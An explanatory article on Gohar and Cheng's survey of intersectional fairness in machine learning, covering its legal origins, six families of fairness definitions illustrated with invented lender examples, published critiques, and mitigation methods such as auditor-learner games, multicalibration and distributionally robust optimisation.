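# Gohar and Cheng's Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning

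## What intersectional fairness means and what the survey covers

Intersectional fairness is a standard for judging machine-learning models, programs that learn from past data to make predictions such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Most fairness tests compare groups by one trait at a time, such as women with men or Black people with white people. An intersectional test also compares combinations, such as Black women with white men. Researchers use the term "protected attributes" for race, gender, age and other traits on which unfair treatment is a concern. The combinations need their own test because a model can appear fair on each attribute separately and still treat people with some combination of attributes badly.

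*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, by Usman Gohar and Lu Cheng, reviews the research on this problem. Gohar was then a doctoral student at Iowa State University, and Cheng is at the University of Illinois Chicago. The nine-page paper appeared in the Survey Track of the 2023 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) proceedings. Gohar and Cheng found that earlier long surveys of fairness in machine learning dealt mainly with one attribute at a time and covered combinations only briefly. They sort the formal definitions of intersectional fairness, which they call notions, into six families. They sort the methods for achieving it into two groups, depending on whether a method needs to know each person's protected attributes. They also cover work on language, ranking and auditing, list 13 datasets with usable combinations of attributes, and describe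 seven open problems.

Gohar and Cheng describe their taxonomy of intersectional fairness notions and learning methods as the first. That claim should be read narrowly, because earlier in 2023 Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi's *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* had already arranged several of the same definitions under three headings from legal scholarship: cumulative discrimination (separate disadvantages that add up), intersectional discrimination (a disadvantage tied to the combination itself) and sequential discrimination (disadvantages at successive steps, such as screening and then interview). Gohar and Cheng's contribution was to sort the definitions by how they work mathematically and to present the training methods alongside them.

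### Groups, individuals and combinations

Research on algorithmic fairness has two main branches, group fairness and individual fairness. Group fairness compares a statistic across groups. Its simplest version is statistical parity, which requires every group to receive the favourable outcome at the same rate. If a lender approves half of its male applicants, for example, it should approve half of its female applicants. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar outcomes, so two applicants with the same income, debts and repayment history should have nearly the same chance of a loan. The hard part of applying it is often finding a measure of how similar two people are.

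Gohar and Cheng place intersectional fairness between group fairness and individual fairness. Each added attribute divides the population into smaller groups, and with enough attributes every person would be in a group of one. No dataset supports a comparison at that level, so every definition in the survey limits which groups to check or how strictly to check them.

The survey takes its terms for groups from Yang, Cisse and Koyejo's *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020). Independent groups are defined by a single attribute, such as women or Black people. Intersectional groups are defined by a combination of attributes, such as Black women. The survey calls the union of the two "gerrymandering groups."

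The number of groups grows at very different rates under the three definitions. For M attributes with two values each, Yang and colleagues count 2M independent groups, 2<sup>M</sup> intersectional groups (those that fix every attribute) and 3<sup>M</sup> gerrymandering groups. For gender, race and age, the counts are 6, 8 and 27. The 27 include the whole population and 12 groups that fix only two attributes, such as Black women of any age. With ten attributes, the counts are 20, 1,024 and 59,049.

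The term "fairness gerrymandering" comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), by Michael Kearns and three co-authors. A politician who gerrymanders draws electoral districts so that an unfair result looks fair. A classifier does something similar when it appears fair on each attribute but badly violates the same standard for some combination of attributes. Kearns and his co-authors point out that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

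An invented lender with 1,100 applicants shows how:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Black men | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| White women | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| White men | 750 | 360 | 48% |
| All women | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All men | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All white applicants | 900 | 450 | 50% |

The lender satisfies statistical parity exactly for gender and for race when each is tested separately, but it approves only 20% of Black women. White women outnumber Black women three to one and have a 60% approval rate, which raises the average for women to 50%. Black men raise the average for Black applicants in the same way.

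If a lender approves 50% of applicants in each of the four combinations of race and gender, it must also approve 50% of women and 50% of Black applicants, because a group's approval rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak conditions, fairness across intersectional groups implies fairness across the broader groups, but that the converse does not hold. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which common fairness algorithms often satisfied the single-attribute test while leaving substantial violations for intersectional groups.

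### From a 1989 law article to face classifiers

The idea is older than the research on algorithms. Kimberlé Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) examined how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In one case, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over a seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it laid off workers by seniority in a later recession, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job.

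The court considered the sex and race claims separately. It found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the same employer. The plaintiffs replied that theirs was not purely a race claim. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", and it worried that recognising Black women as a class would lead to endless new classes formed by permutation. The 3<sup>M</sup> above raises a similar concern about the number of groups.

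Crenshaw argued that the court had defined sex discrimination by white women's experience and race discrimination by Black men's, so Black women were protected only as far as their experience matched one or the other. The lender in the table would also have won under the court's reasoning.

She also analysed *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, which had the opposite problem. The court accepted that the plaintiff could represent Black women but limited her to statistics on Black women alone, and that sample was too small to prove anything. Machine learning researchers now call this data sparsity, meaning that the data include too few people from a group to estimate how a model treats them.

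Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gave the idea its best-known application to software. For *Gender Shades* (2018) they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and by skin type, with a dermatologist giving the definitive skin labels. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through three commercial systems that classify a face as female or male. The error rates were:

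| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy for these 2017 products ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. But for women with the darkest of the six skin types, MIT News reported error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% in two of the systems, only slightly better than random guessing. Gohar (2023) writes in a summary of the survey for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that bad press over such disparities led companies to pull back their facial recognition systems.

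Gohar and Cheng cite this audit to show that a model can appear fair on independent groups but not at their intersections, though the audit's results don't fully support this. Microsoft's system misclassified 10.7% of women against 2.6% of men, and 12.9% of darker-skinned people against 0.7% of lighter-skinned people, so testing either attribute alone would have revealed a disparity. Those tests would not have shown how high the error rate was for darker-skinned women, or how heavily the errors were concentrated among them. This is a milder failure than the lender's, where the single-attribute tests found no disparity.

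### Does every gap at an intersection count?

Gohar and Cheng start from Crenshaw's theory, which they summarise as the claim that interaction between dimensions of identity "produces unique and differing levels of discrimination" for different subgroups. In their sense, a model is intersectionally fair when a chosen fairness criterion holds, at least approximately, for groups defined by several attributes together. They give no single formula for this, and the six families of definitions they cover (subgroup, calibration-based, metric-based, differential, max-min and probabilistic fairness) make it precise in different ways.

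In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (AIES 2025), Deborah Dormah Kanubala and Isabel Valera object to calling every kind of multi-attribute discrimination "intersectional", and they name the survey among the works that do so. They argue that in legal and social theory the word refers more narrowly to a disadvantage that cannot be explained by adding up the disadvantages of each attribute. The philosopher Youjin Kong criticised the field on related grounds in 2022.

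Roy and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two examples. A minimum height for security jobs excludes more women than men, and more people of some nationalities than others, so women of a nationality that is shorter on average face two separable disadvantages added together. A ban on headscarves for teachers, by contrast, falls specifically on religious Muslim women, and one cannot split its effect into a part that falls on women and a part that falls on Muslims.

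Two more invented lenders put numbers on this. Suppose they approve applicants at these rates:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 60% | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| Lender B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 35% |

At lender A, being a woman costs 10 percentage points and being Black costs 15. Black women lose 25 points, which is just the sum. At lender B neither attribute costs anything alone, and the combination costs 25. Kanubala and Valera measure the difference with an interaction term:

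interaction = (Black women) − (white women) − (Black men) + (white men)

For lender A this gives 35 − 50 − 45 + 60 = 0, and for lender B 35 − 60 − 60 + 60 = −25. But a metric that divides the lowest approval rate by the highest gives 35/60, or about 0.58, for both. An auditor with only that figure could not tell the two lenders apart. (The lender with 1,100 applicants is an extreme case of the second kind: 20 − 60 − 60 + 48 = −52 points.)

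To test existing metrics, Kanubala and Valera generated five artificial datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each. One had no bias, and the others had bias from a single attribute, from two attributes whose effects add, from the interaction alone, and from all of these sources combined. The metrics stayed near zero on the unbiased dataset, and they were higher on the additive dataset than on the interaction-only one. Kanubala and Valera concluded that current metrics often fail to detect discrimination that is specifically intersectional.

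Their own results support a weaker claim, that the metrics register this kind of discrimination but do not identify where a gap comes from. When they strengthened the interaction while holding the additive effects at zero, every metric they tried rose steadily. The interaction-only dataset also does not match the definition it is meant to illustrate. Under that definition, women and men must have equal average outcomes, and so must Black and white people. In the simulation, half the applicants are women and half are Black, independently of each other. The interaction changes outcomes only for Black women, which also moves the averages for all women and all Black people. With four groups of equal size, the averages can balance only if white men have the same average outcome as Black women. The authors acknowledge that they have not yet tested real data or attributes with more than two values.

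In the survey's defense, Crenshaw herself used the broader sense. She wrote that Black women often experience "double-discrimination", the combined effects of racial and sexual bias, and that they sometimes experience discrimination that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". A metric that detected only the second kind would not flag lender A, which approves barely a third of its Black female applicants.

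The source of the gap also does not matter much when setting a target. Roy and colleagues observe that ensuring statistical fairness for subgroups also ensures it for the larger groups, and so addresses both kinds of disparity. If lenders A and B each approved all four groups at the same rate, both the additive penalty and the interaction would disappear. Gohar and Cheng also recognize the narrower idea. They note that an intersectional identity can bring biases that do not exist in its constituent groups, and they recommend research on causal approaches, which is also Kanubala and Valera's main recommendation. Gohar and Cheng's example, *Gender Shades*, fits the narrow sense too. The interaction term for its error rates is 13.1 points for Microsoft, 28.6 for Face++ and 15.9 for IBM. Among the South African photographs, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody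 else.

The objection does hold for diagnosis. Someone repairing lender A could look for one rule that hurts women and another that hurts Black applicants. That search would find nothing at lender B, where the rule at fault hurts only Black women. The difference matters even more in law. Roy and colleagues explain that a claimant with additive disadvantages can usually get a full review by raising each ground separately, whereas a court that separates the grounds tends to miss an intersectional claim, as happened in *DeGraffenreid*. Auditors could report the interaction term next to the overall gap, since it needs only the four approval rates that an intersectional audit already collects, but the estimate would be unreliable with few Black women in the data. Recent work has mostly focused on this problem of small samples. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) still defines intersectional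 groups as simple combinations of attributes, and its new metrics test whether a group's outcomes differ from everyone else's by more than sampling noise would explain.

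## The six definitions of fairness in the survey

A formal definition of intersectional fairness must specify which groups to compare, what to compare, and how much difference to allow when some groups contain only a few people. The survey's six families of definitions differ on these points. For four of them, an approval table is enough to compute a score. The invented lender with 1,100 applicants is a useful test case because it approves half of each sex and half of each race but only 20% of Black women. Some of the survey's formulas differ from those in the original papers, and a few of these discrepancies change the result.

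### Subgroup fairness

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A model satisfies subgroup fairness at level γ if, for every group g in a chosen collection,

P(g) × |P(approved) − P(approved | g)| ≤ γ

P(g) is the group's share of the population, and the second factor is the distance between the group's approval rate and the overall rate. Another version compares false positive rates, which measure how often the model wrongly approves people whose true outcome is negative, such as applicants who would default. The collection of groups can be very large, but it can't include every possible group, because any imperfect model is "unfair" to the set of people it misclassified.

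For the lender's Black women the formula gives 50/1100 × 0.30, and for its white men 750/1100 × 0.02. Both equal 15/1100, or about 0.014, as do the results for Black men and white women. Black women's 30-point shortfall therefore counts the same as white men's 2-point one. An auditor who set γ at 0.02 would pass this lender.

The gap is weighted because an approval rate measured on few people is noisy. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points for the 50 Black women and 1.8 points for the 750 white men. The weighted gap compares the share of all applicants who are both in the group and approved with the share expected if group membership and approval were unrelated, so it doesn't divide by the size of the group. With 1,100 applicants, the standard error of the first share is at most 1.5 points, however small the group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves more generally that, with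 enough data overall and a collection of groups that is not too complex, the measured weighted gaps are close to the true ones for all the groups at once.

Weighting gaps by group size disadvantages minorities. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, give the example of a model that approves 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The model's fairness score improves as the minority shrinks, even though the treatment of each member stays the same. In census data, they found that a group's weighted gap tended to rise with its size, so a small minority would rarely determine the final score. They accept that a utilitarian could defend this weighting, since reducing unfairness for a large group may do more good in total.

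### Calibration-based fairness

Calibration concerns predicted probabilities. If a model gives 100 applicants a 60% chance of repaying, about 60 of them should repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require this within every group in a large collection, and call the requirement multicalibration. For each group S and each predicted value v, it demands that

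|average of (v − true probability) among members of S who were given v| ≤ α

after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group.

The collection needs to include groups within groups. Suppose half the members of a community are certain to repay and half are certain to default, and the model gives them all a 50% chance of repaying. The model is perfectly calibrated for the community, but it gives the members who would repay too low a chance. If the collection also contains those members as a group, the model violates multicalibration.

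Gohar and Cheng print a different formula:

|E[c(x) · (y − v) | f(x) = v]| ≤ α

Here E is an average, f(x) is the prediction, y is the outcome, and c(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The survey's definition averages over everyone who received the prediction v, so it shrinks a small group's error. If a group makes up 5% of the applicants rated at 50%, and 90% of its members repay, the error is 0.40 under the original definition and 0.02 under the survey's. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose the original, relative version so that errors could not be hidden by being spread over many tiny categories. Their learning guarantees still cover only groups above a minimum share of the population.

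Multiaccuracy is weaker and cheaper. It requires only that the average prediction for each group match the average outcome. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, define it as

E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α

with a negative copy of each c included so that the test catches errors in both directions. The survey omits the inner brackets and prints E[c(x) · f(x) − y(x)], which subtracts the whole population's outcomes from one group's predictions. Take a model that predicts certain repayment for a group of 5% in which nobody repays, while half of all applicants do. The misprinted formula gives 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45, a comfortable pass. The correct one gives an error of 0.05.

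Even the correct version misses a good deal. If everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying, a model can assign 100% to half of them and 0% to the rest, and the average still comes out right. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, built a hierarchy between the two notions by adding a weight w that depends on the prediction:

|E[c(x) · w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α

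A constant weight gives multiaccuracy. Level k of the hierarchy uses polynomials of degree up to k − 1 as weights, and weights that pick out narrow intervals of predictions give full multicalibration. Level 2 is enough to detect the overconfident model, since setting w equal to the prediction gives ½ × (½ − 1) = −¼ within the group, well away from zero. When there are many possible outcomes, the low levels need much less data than full multicalibration, because the data they need grow only polynomially with the number of outcome classes rather than exponentially.

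None of these notions requires equal approval rates. A lender could be perfectly calibrated and still reject most Black women if past discrimination had lowered their incomes and therefore their repayment rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration does not address unfair data. They defend it for cases such as Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Equalising predicted risk between those groups would make the predictions worse for everyone. Multicalibration suits predictions of fact better than decisions about who gets a loan.

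### Metric-based fairness

The metric-based definitions start from individual fairness, so they can do without a list of groups. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, found that the strict rule, which applies to every pair of similar people, does not carry over from training data to the wider population. They relaxed it to cover all but a small share of randomly drawn pairs. In the survey's notation,

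P(|f(x) − f(x′)| ≥ d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α

where d measures how different two people are for the task at hand, γ is a small allowance, and α is the share of pairs that may break the rule.

Gohar and Cheng write that this definition protects every group larger than α, but the protection is only partial. If a group is 10% of the population, 18% of random pairs contain one member and one outsider, so setting α at 0.09 lets the model break the rule for half of those pairs.

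A measure d that relies on credit histories shaped by discrimination will treat the resulting differences as legitimate. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) makes d easier to find by learning about it from random samples. Its definition, metric multifairness, requires that for every set of pairs in a chosen collection, the average difference in treatment be no more than the average distance plus a tolerance τ. Because the rule applies to averages, it can miss a badly treated pair among well-treated ones. The survey's Definition 5 names the tolerance τ but prints γ, and it omits the words "for every set".

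### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues began from the four-fifths rule, a guideline in the US Code of Federal Regulations. Under that rule, there is evidence of adverse impact if a disadvantaged group's rate of a favourable outcome is less than 80% of an advantaged group's. Differential fairness replaces the fixed threshold with a sliding scale and applies it to all intersectional groups. A model is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of groups s<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>j</sub>,

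e<sup>−ε</sup> ≤ P(y | s<sub>i</sub>) / P(y | s<sub>j</sub>) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>

Equal rates give ε = 0, and a ratio of 80% gives ε = 0.22. Each group must have some members, so the original definition requires P(s) > 0. The survey's version of this condition is 0 ≤ P(s) ≤ 1, which excludes nothing, not even empty groups.

The lender approves Black men and white women at three times the rate of Black women, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. Group size does not affect ε. Foulds and colleagues also prove that a limit on ε for the full combinations of attributes holds, at the same value, for any subset of the attributes.

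Because the definition covers every outcome, it can be much stricter than the four-fifths rule. In an invented university example from the same paper, admission rates range from 69% to 93% across four groups. The ratio of those rates would give an ε of about 0.30, but refusal rates range from 7% to 31%, and their ratio raises ε to 1.51. When an outcome is rare, a difference of a few percentage points can largely determine ε.

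Foulds and colleagues also propose subtracting the ε of the training data from the ε of the model to measure how much unfairness the model adds. An ordinary classifier trained on census data had an ε of 1.65, which was 0.27 higher than that of the data. This test is milder because it doesn't count disparity already in the data.

### Max-min fairness

Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, compute any chosen statistic for every intersectional group and divide the lowest value by the highest:

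score = min P(approved | g) / max P(approved | g)

A score of 1 means equality. The survey describes the ratio as maximum to minimum, but it also says that values below 1 indicate disparity, which fits only the original definition, where the minimum is divided by the maximum. The lender scores 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. For approval rates, this measure is close to differential fairness in another notation, since e<sup>−1.10</sup> is also 0.33.

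The ratio can also compare error rates. Ghosh and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam, and counted how often it wrongly predicted failure. The rate was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men. Across combinations of race and gender, it ranged from 0.24% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men, a ratio of about 0.04. For Black women it was 3.9%, more than twice the rate for men as a whole. Their method needs fixed categories, so it works poorly for multiracial people and for continuous attributes such as age.

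Gohar and Cheng connect max-min fairness with the philosopher John Rawls, who accepted inequalities that improve the position of the worst-off. The ratio does not follow that principle. A lender that approves 20% of every group scores a perfect 1, while one that approves 50% of Black women and 60% of everyone else scores 0.83, even though it approves a larger share of every group.

### Probabilistic fairness

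Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, drop the demand that every group be protected. Their test picks a decision at random, then independently picks two people who received that same decision and compares their groups. The unfairness U is the absolute logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' rates for that outcome. A model is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if

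P(U > ε) ≤ δ

Under this definition, at most a share δ of the draws may give a comparison worse than ε. The survey prints ≥ in place of >. This usually makes no difference, but it does for the lender, which approves white men at exactly four-fifths of the rate for Black men. With ε set at that ratio, 24% of draws exceed it and 45% equal or exceed it.

If δ is 0.05, the lender's ε falls from 1.10 to 0.43. If δ is 0.10, ε is 0.26, which comes from the difference in refusal rates between white men and Black men, and the treatment of Black women does not affect the score.

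Molina and Loiseau argue that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is fair to an extent, and that the few people affected could perhaps be compensated directly. Their technical reason for using a probabilistic measure is that, with continuous attributes, the strict worst-case measure can be infinite even for simple distributions, while the probabilistic one stays finite.

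### Adding a group of five

Suppose five more people apply, all from a fifth group, and the lender rejects all of them. The scores become:

| Definition | Original four groups | With the group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness (γ) | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 1.10 | infinite |
| Differential fairness, smoothed (α = 1) | 1.04 | 1.43 |
| Max-min ratio | 0.33 | 0 |
| Probabilistic fairness (ε at δ = 0.05) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

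The five newcomers barely change the results under subgroup and probabilistic fairness. The results under differential and max-min fairness now depend entirely on them, but five refusals are weak evidence of unfairness. A lender that approved people by tossing a coin would reject all five members of such a group one time in 32. With ten two-valued attributes and five people in each of the 1,024 combinations, it would reject everyone in about 32 groups by chance.

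Foulds and colleagues make ε finite again with a Dirichlet prior, a standard Bayesian device that works like adding imaginary people to the data. Before computing any rates, the auditor adds α approvals and α refusals to each group:

estimated approval rate = (approvals + α) / (applicants + 2α)

With α = 1, the group of five has an estimated approval rate of 1/7, or 14%, and ε is 1.43. With α = 0.1, ε is 3.44, and with α = 0.01 it is 5.71. The auditor's choice of α affects the score more than the five decisions do. Molina and Loiseau add that a group with no applicants gets an estimate of 50%, so even if the model would treat its members worst of all, the smoothed score doesn't reveal this. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, also say that smoothed differential fairness becomes uninformative when there are many attributes. They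 chose subgroup fairness partly because it takes sparse data into account, though they concede that its neglect of small groups is a shortcoming.

### Objections to making allowances for small groups

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that some of these definitions solve the statistical problem in a way that fails the people they should protect. They mainly criticize the weighting in subgroup fairness. If one group is ten times smaller than another, the definition allows the model's performance for it to be ten times further from the average. If the limit is 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group below 1% of the population and still pass.

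They also argue that the weighting can reward an organisation for collecting less data about a minority. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The gap, weighted by the group's share of the data, is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the organisation collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper misprints this as .014), and a model that passed may now fail. The example keeps overall accuracy at 85%, but accuracy would fall as the group's share grew. With that fall included, the weighted gap still rises to about 0.11.

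Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in real datasets by training models on growing samples of small groups. In two of the four datasets they report, the weighted gap rose for every small group, and in the other two it rose, at least at first, for nearly all of them. When they enlarged the whole dataset evenly, the gap stayed level or tended to fall, so the incentive comes from changing a group's share of the data. An auditor who knows the group's true share of the population could remove much of the problem by using that share as the weight, but small groups would still be held to a lower standard.

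Gohar and Cheng fault probabilistic fairness because it is presented as a measure of equality but allows severe unfairness to a few people as long as they are few enough. With a δ of 0.10, for example, the lender can satisfy the definition no matter how it treats all 50 Black women. Molina and Loiseau intended this tradeoff, so the dispute is about whether a definition that makes it should be called intersectional fairness.

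As an alternative, Himmelreich and colleagues propose setting one minimum level of performance, c, for every group and testing whether each group reaches it. For a group of n people with measured performance m, they compute

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

The "optimist's" test treats the model as fair unless some group's upper bound is below c. The "pessimist's" test treats it as unfair unless every group's lower bound is above c. In the lender example, the bounds on Black women's approval rate are 11% and 29%. If the minimum, c, is 40%, the lender fails both tests. If it is 25%, the lender passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's.

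These tests apply the same minimum to everyone and make the uncertainty visible. They check whether each group fares well enough rather than whether groups fare equally, so a lender that approved 60% of one group and 95% of another could pass. The optimist's test might discourage data collection, because bad treatment of a group is harder to detect when the data includes few of its members. In the paper's experiments on 18 datasets, however, the test's score tended to rise with more data.

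The simple formula fails for the smallest groups. For the five rejected applicants, m is 0, so the standard error is also 0 and both bounds are 0%. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 45%. The authors' results include a lower bound of −11% for a group of one person. They present the tests as illustrations and leave open how to correct for testing many overlapping groups at once. Without a correction, the optimist's test would wrongly flag about one in twenty groups whose true performance is exactly at the minimum.

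## Methods for making models fairer to intersectional groups

Once an auditor has found that a lender approves only 20% of Black women, someone has to change the model. Researchers call this mitigation, and it can alter the training data, the training process or the finished model's predictions. Gohar and Cheng's survey divides the methods into two groups. The first group uses people's protected attributes. Most of these methods alter the training process or the predictions, and most aim to satisfy a definition from one of the six families. The second group is meant for developers who don't have people's protected attributes, often because of privacy laws. Nearly all of these methods alter the training process.

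### A game between a Learner and an Auditor

With two or three attributes, a developer can list every group and set a fairness limit for each. With 18 two-valued attributes there are about 387 million groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* avoids the list by setting up a game between two algorithms. The Learner chooses a classifier, and the Auditor chooses a group. The Learner tries to minimise the following quantity, and the Auditor tries to maximise it:

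error rate + C × (weighted gap of the chosen group − γ)

The weighted gap is the one from subgroup fairness, here for false positive rates, and γ is its limit. C sets the size of the penalty. The game runs in rounds:

1. The Auditor looks at all the classifiers so far and searches for the group with the largest weighted gap. If no gap exceeds γ, it imposes no penalty.
2. The Learner averages the Auditor's past penalties and trains a new classifier that takes them into account.
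3. After many rounds, the developer keeps the whole collection of classifiers and draws one at random for each decision.

The penalties change how much each mistake counts. Suppose the model wrongly approves members of some group too often, and the group makes up 5% of the applicants who would default. With the full penalty on this group and C = 10, wrongly approving a member counts 1 + 10 × 0.95 = 10.5 times as much as an ordinary mistake, while wrongly approving anyone else counts 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 times as much. The next classifier will be stricter with the group and more lenient with everyone else.

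Kearns and his co-authors prove that one version of the game gets close to the best fair classifier in a polynomial number of rounds if both players can search perfectly. The guarantee is of little practical use because, for 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 105 million rounds. The authors therefore ran a simpler version, fictitious play, which is certain to converge only in the limit.

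They tested it on data about 1,994 American communities, predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The data had 18 protected attributes, such as racial makeup and income by race. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The classifiers ranged from an error rate of about 12% with a weighted gap of 0.025 to an error rate of about 21% with no gap. Always predicting "low crime" gives a 30% error rate and is perfectly fair by this definition, so removing the gap gave up about half of the model's advantage over that trivial rule. These results come from the training data. The Auditor also used linear regression instead of a perfect search, so it may have missed groups with larger weighted gaps.

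### Why auditing is hard

The Auditor's search is as hard as a known problem called weak agnostic learning, which is to find a rule that predicts a yes-or-no label slightly better than a coin toss, provided that some rule in a given collection can do so. Formally, a collection is (ε, ε′)-weakly agnostically learnable if a fast algorithm can, with high probability, find a rule with an error rate of at most ½ − ε′ whenever the best rule in the collection has an error rate of at most ½ − ε, where ε′ is no larger than ε. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the collection has to be exactly right.

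The two problems match because an unfairly treated group gives a rule for predicting the model's decisions. The lender with 1,100 applicants approves exactly half of them, so a coin toss predicts 50% of its decisions correctly. The rule "Black women are rejected and everyone else is approved" predicts 580 decisions correctly, or 52.7%. That 2.7-point advantage is twice the weighted gap for Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves that the link holds in both directions for models that approve half of all people. A group with a weighted gap of γ gives a rule that is right at least ½ + γ of the time. Conversely, a rule that is right ½ + γ of the time gives a group with a weighted gap of at least γ/2.

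Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm solves every case of weak agnostic learning, even when the rules are simple combinations of attributes, and the same therefore holds for auditing. This matters only when there are many attributes, since a computer can easily check all 59,049 groups that ten two-valued attributes produce.

### Correcting a finished model's predictions

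Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to match real outcomes within every group, and a model can be adjusted to meet this requirement without retraining. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' procedure searches for a group, and a narrow range of predictions within it, where the average prediction is too far from the average outcome. It shifts those predictions by the size of the error and searches again. If a model gives some Black women a 50% chance of repaying and 90% of them repay, the procedure raises their predictions to 90%. It must then recheck other groups, because the change also affects the averages for all women and all Black applicants.

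The process must end, because correcting an error of Δ in the predictions for a share p of the population lowers the mean squared error by pΔ², and the mean squared error can't fall below zero. If the women in the example are 1% of the population, correcting their predictions lowers the mean squared error by 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.0016. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate, at least on the data used, whereas the Learner had to give up accuracy. The search for a miscalibrated group is still a weak agnostic learning problem.

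InfoFair, a 2022 method by Jian Kang and colleagues, trains a model to reduce the mutual information between its predictions and all the protected attributes together, without relying on a special intersectional definition of fairness. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, and it is zero only when they are independent. The mutual information between the lender's decisions and race alone is zero, as it is for gender alone, but it is 0.015 for race and gender together (0.69 would mean that they fully determined the decision). Because mutual information is an average over people, a very small group adds little to it, as with subgroup fairness.

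### Methods that do without demographic data

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where a person's loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction was. If 95% of people have a loss of 0.2 and 5% have a loss of 0.8, the average is 0.23, which hides the 0.8. An alternative is to minimise the loss of the worst-off group:

worst-group loss = max over groups s of (average loss in s)

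By this standard, a model that gave everyone a loss of 0.25 would be much better, though its average loss would be slightly higher. But a developer who doesn't know who belongs to which group can't compute the worst-group loss directly.

In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a way around this, called distributionally robust optimisation. The algorithm weights people so that the weighted average loss is as large as possible, then trains the model to reduce that loss. To keep the weights from becoming too extreme, their chi-squared divergence, which is their average squared distance from 1, is limited to r. Putting all the weight on 5% of people gives each of them a weight of 20 and everyone else a weight of 0, so the divergence is 0.05 × 19² + 0.95 × 1² = 19. With r = 19, the worst-case loss in the example is therefore 0.8, the same as the hidden group's loss, even though the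 algorithm was not given group labels.

Gohar and Cheng note that the method can fit noisy outliers, since the calculation would be the same if the 5% were mislabelled records scattered across the population. Preethi Lahoti and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with adversarial reweighting, in which a second neural network identifies regions of the data where the model makes large errors and increases their weight. A region has to be identifiable from the data, so isolated bad records are harder to single out. According to the survey, the regions with high errors corresponded to intersectional groups such as Black women.

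Gohar and Cheng's main criticism is that adversarial reweighting may fail groups whose membership is hard to infer from the other data. If Black women had the same mix of incomes, jobs and postcodes as everyone else, they would make up their usual share of any region the second network selected, so it couldn't raise their weight relative to others. Distributionally robust optimisation could still give them more weight because it responds to individual losses, but the model couldn't make different predictions for them if it couldn't distinguish them from other applicants. Gohar and Cheng also note that these methods improve the position of the worst-off, while the law may require equality between groups. Without demographic data, a developer can't check whether either method has helped the intended groups.

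### Do the methods help?

A mitigation method can make a model fairer by a ratio measure without helping anyone. Suppose it lowers the model's accuracy for one group from 90% to 65% and leaves it at 60% for another. The ratio of the lower to the higher accuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.92, but the first group is worse off and the second has gained nothing, an outcome philosophers call levelling down.

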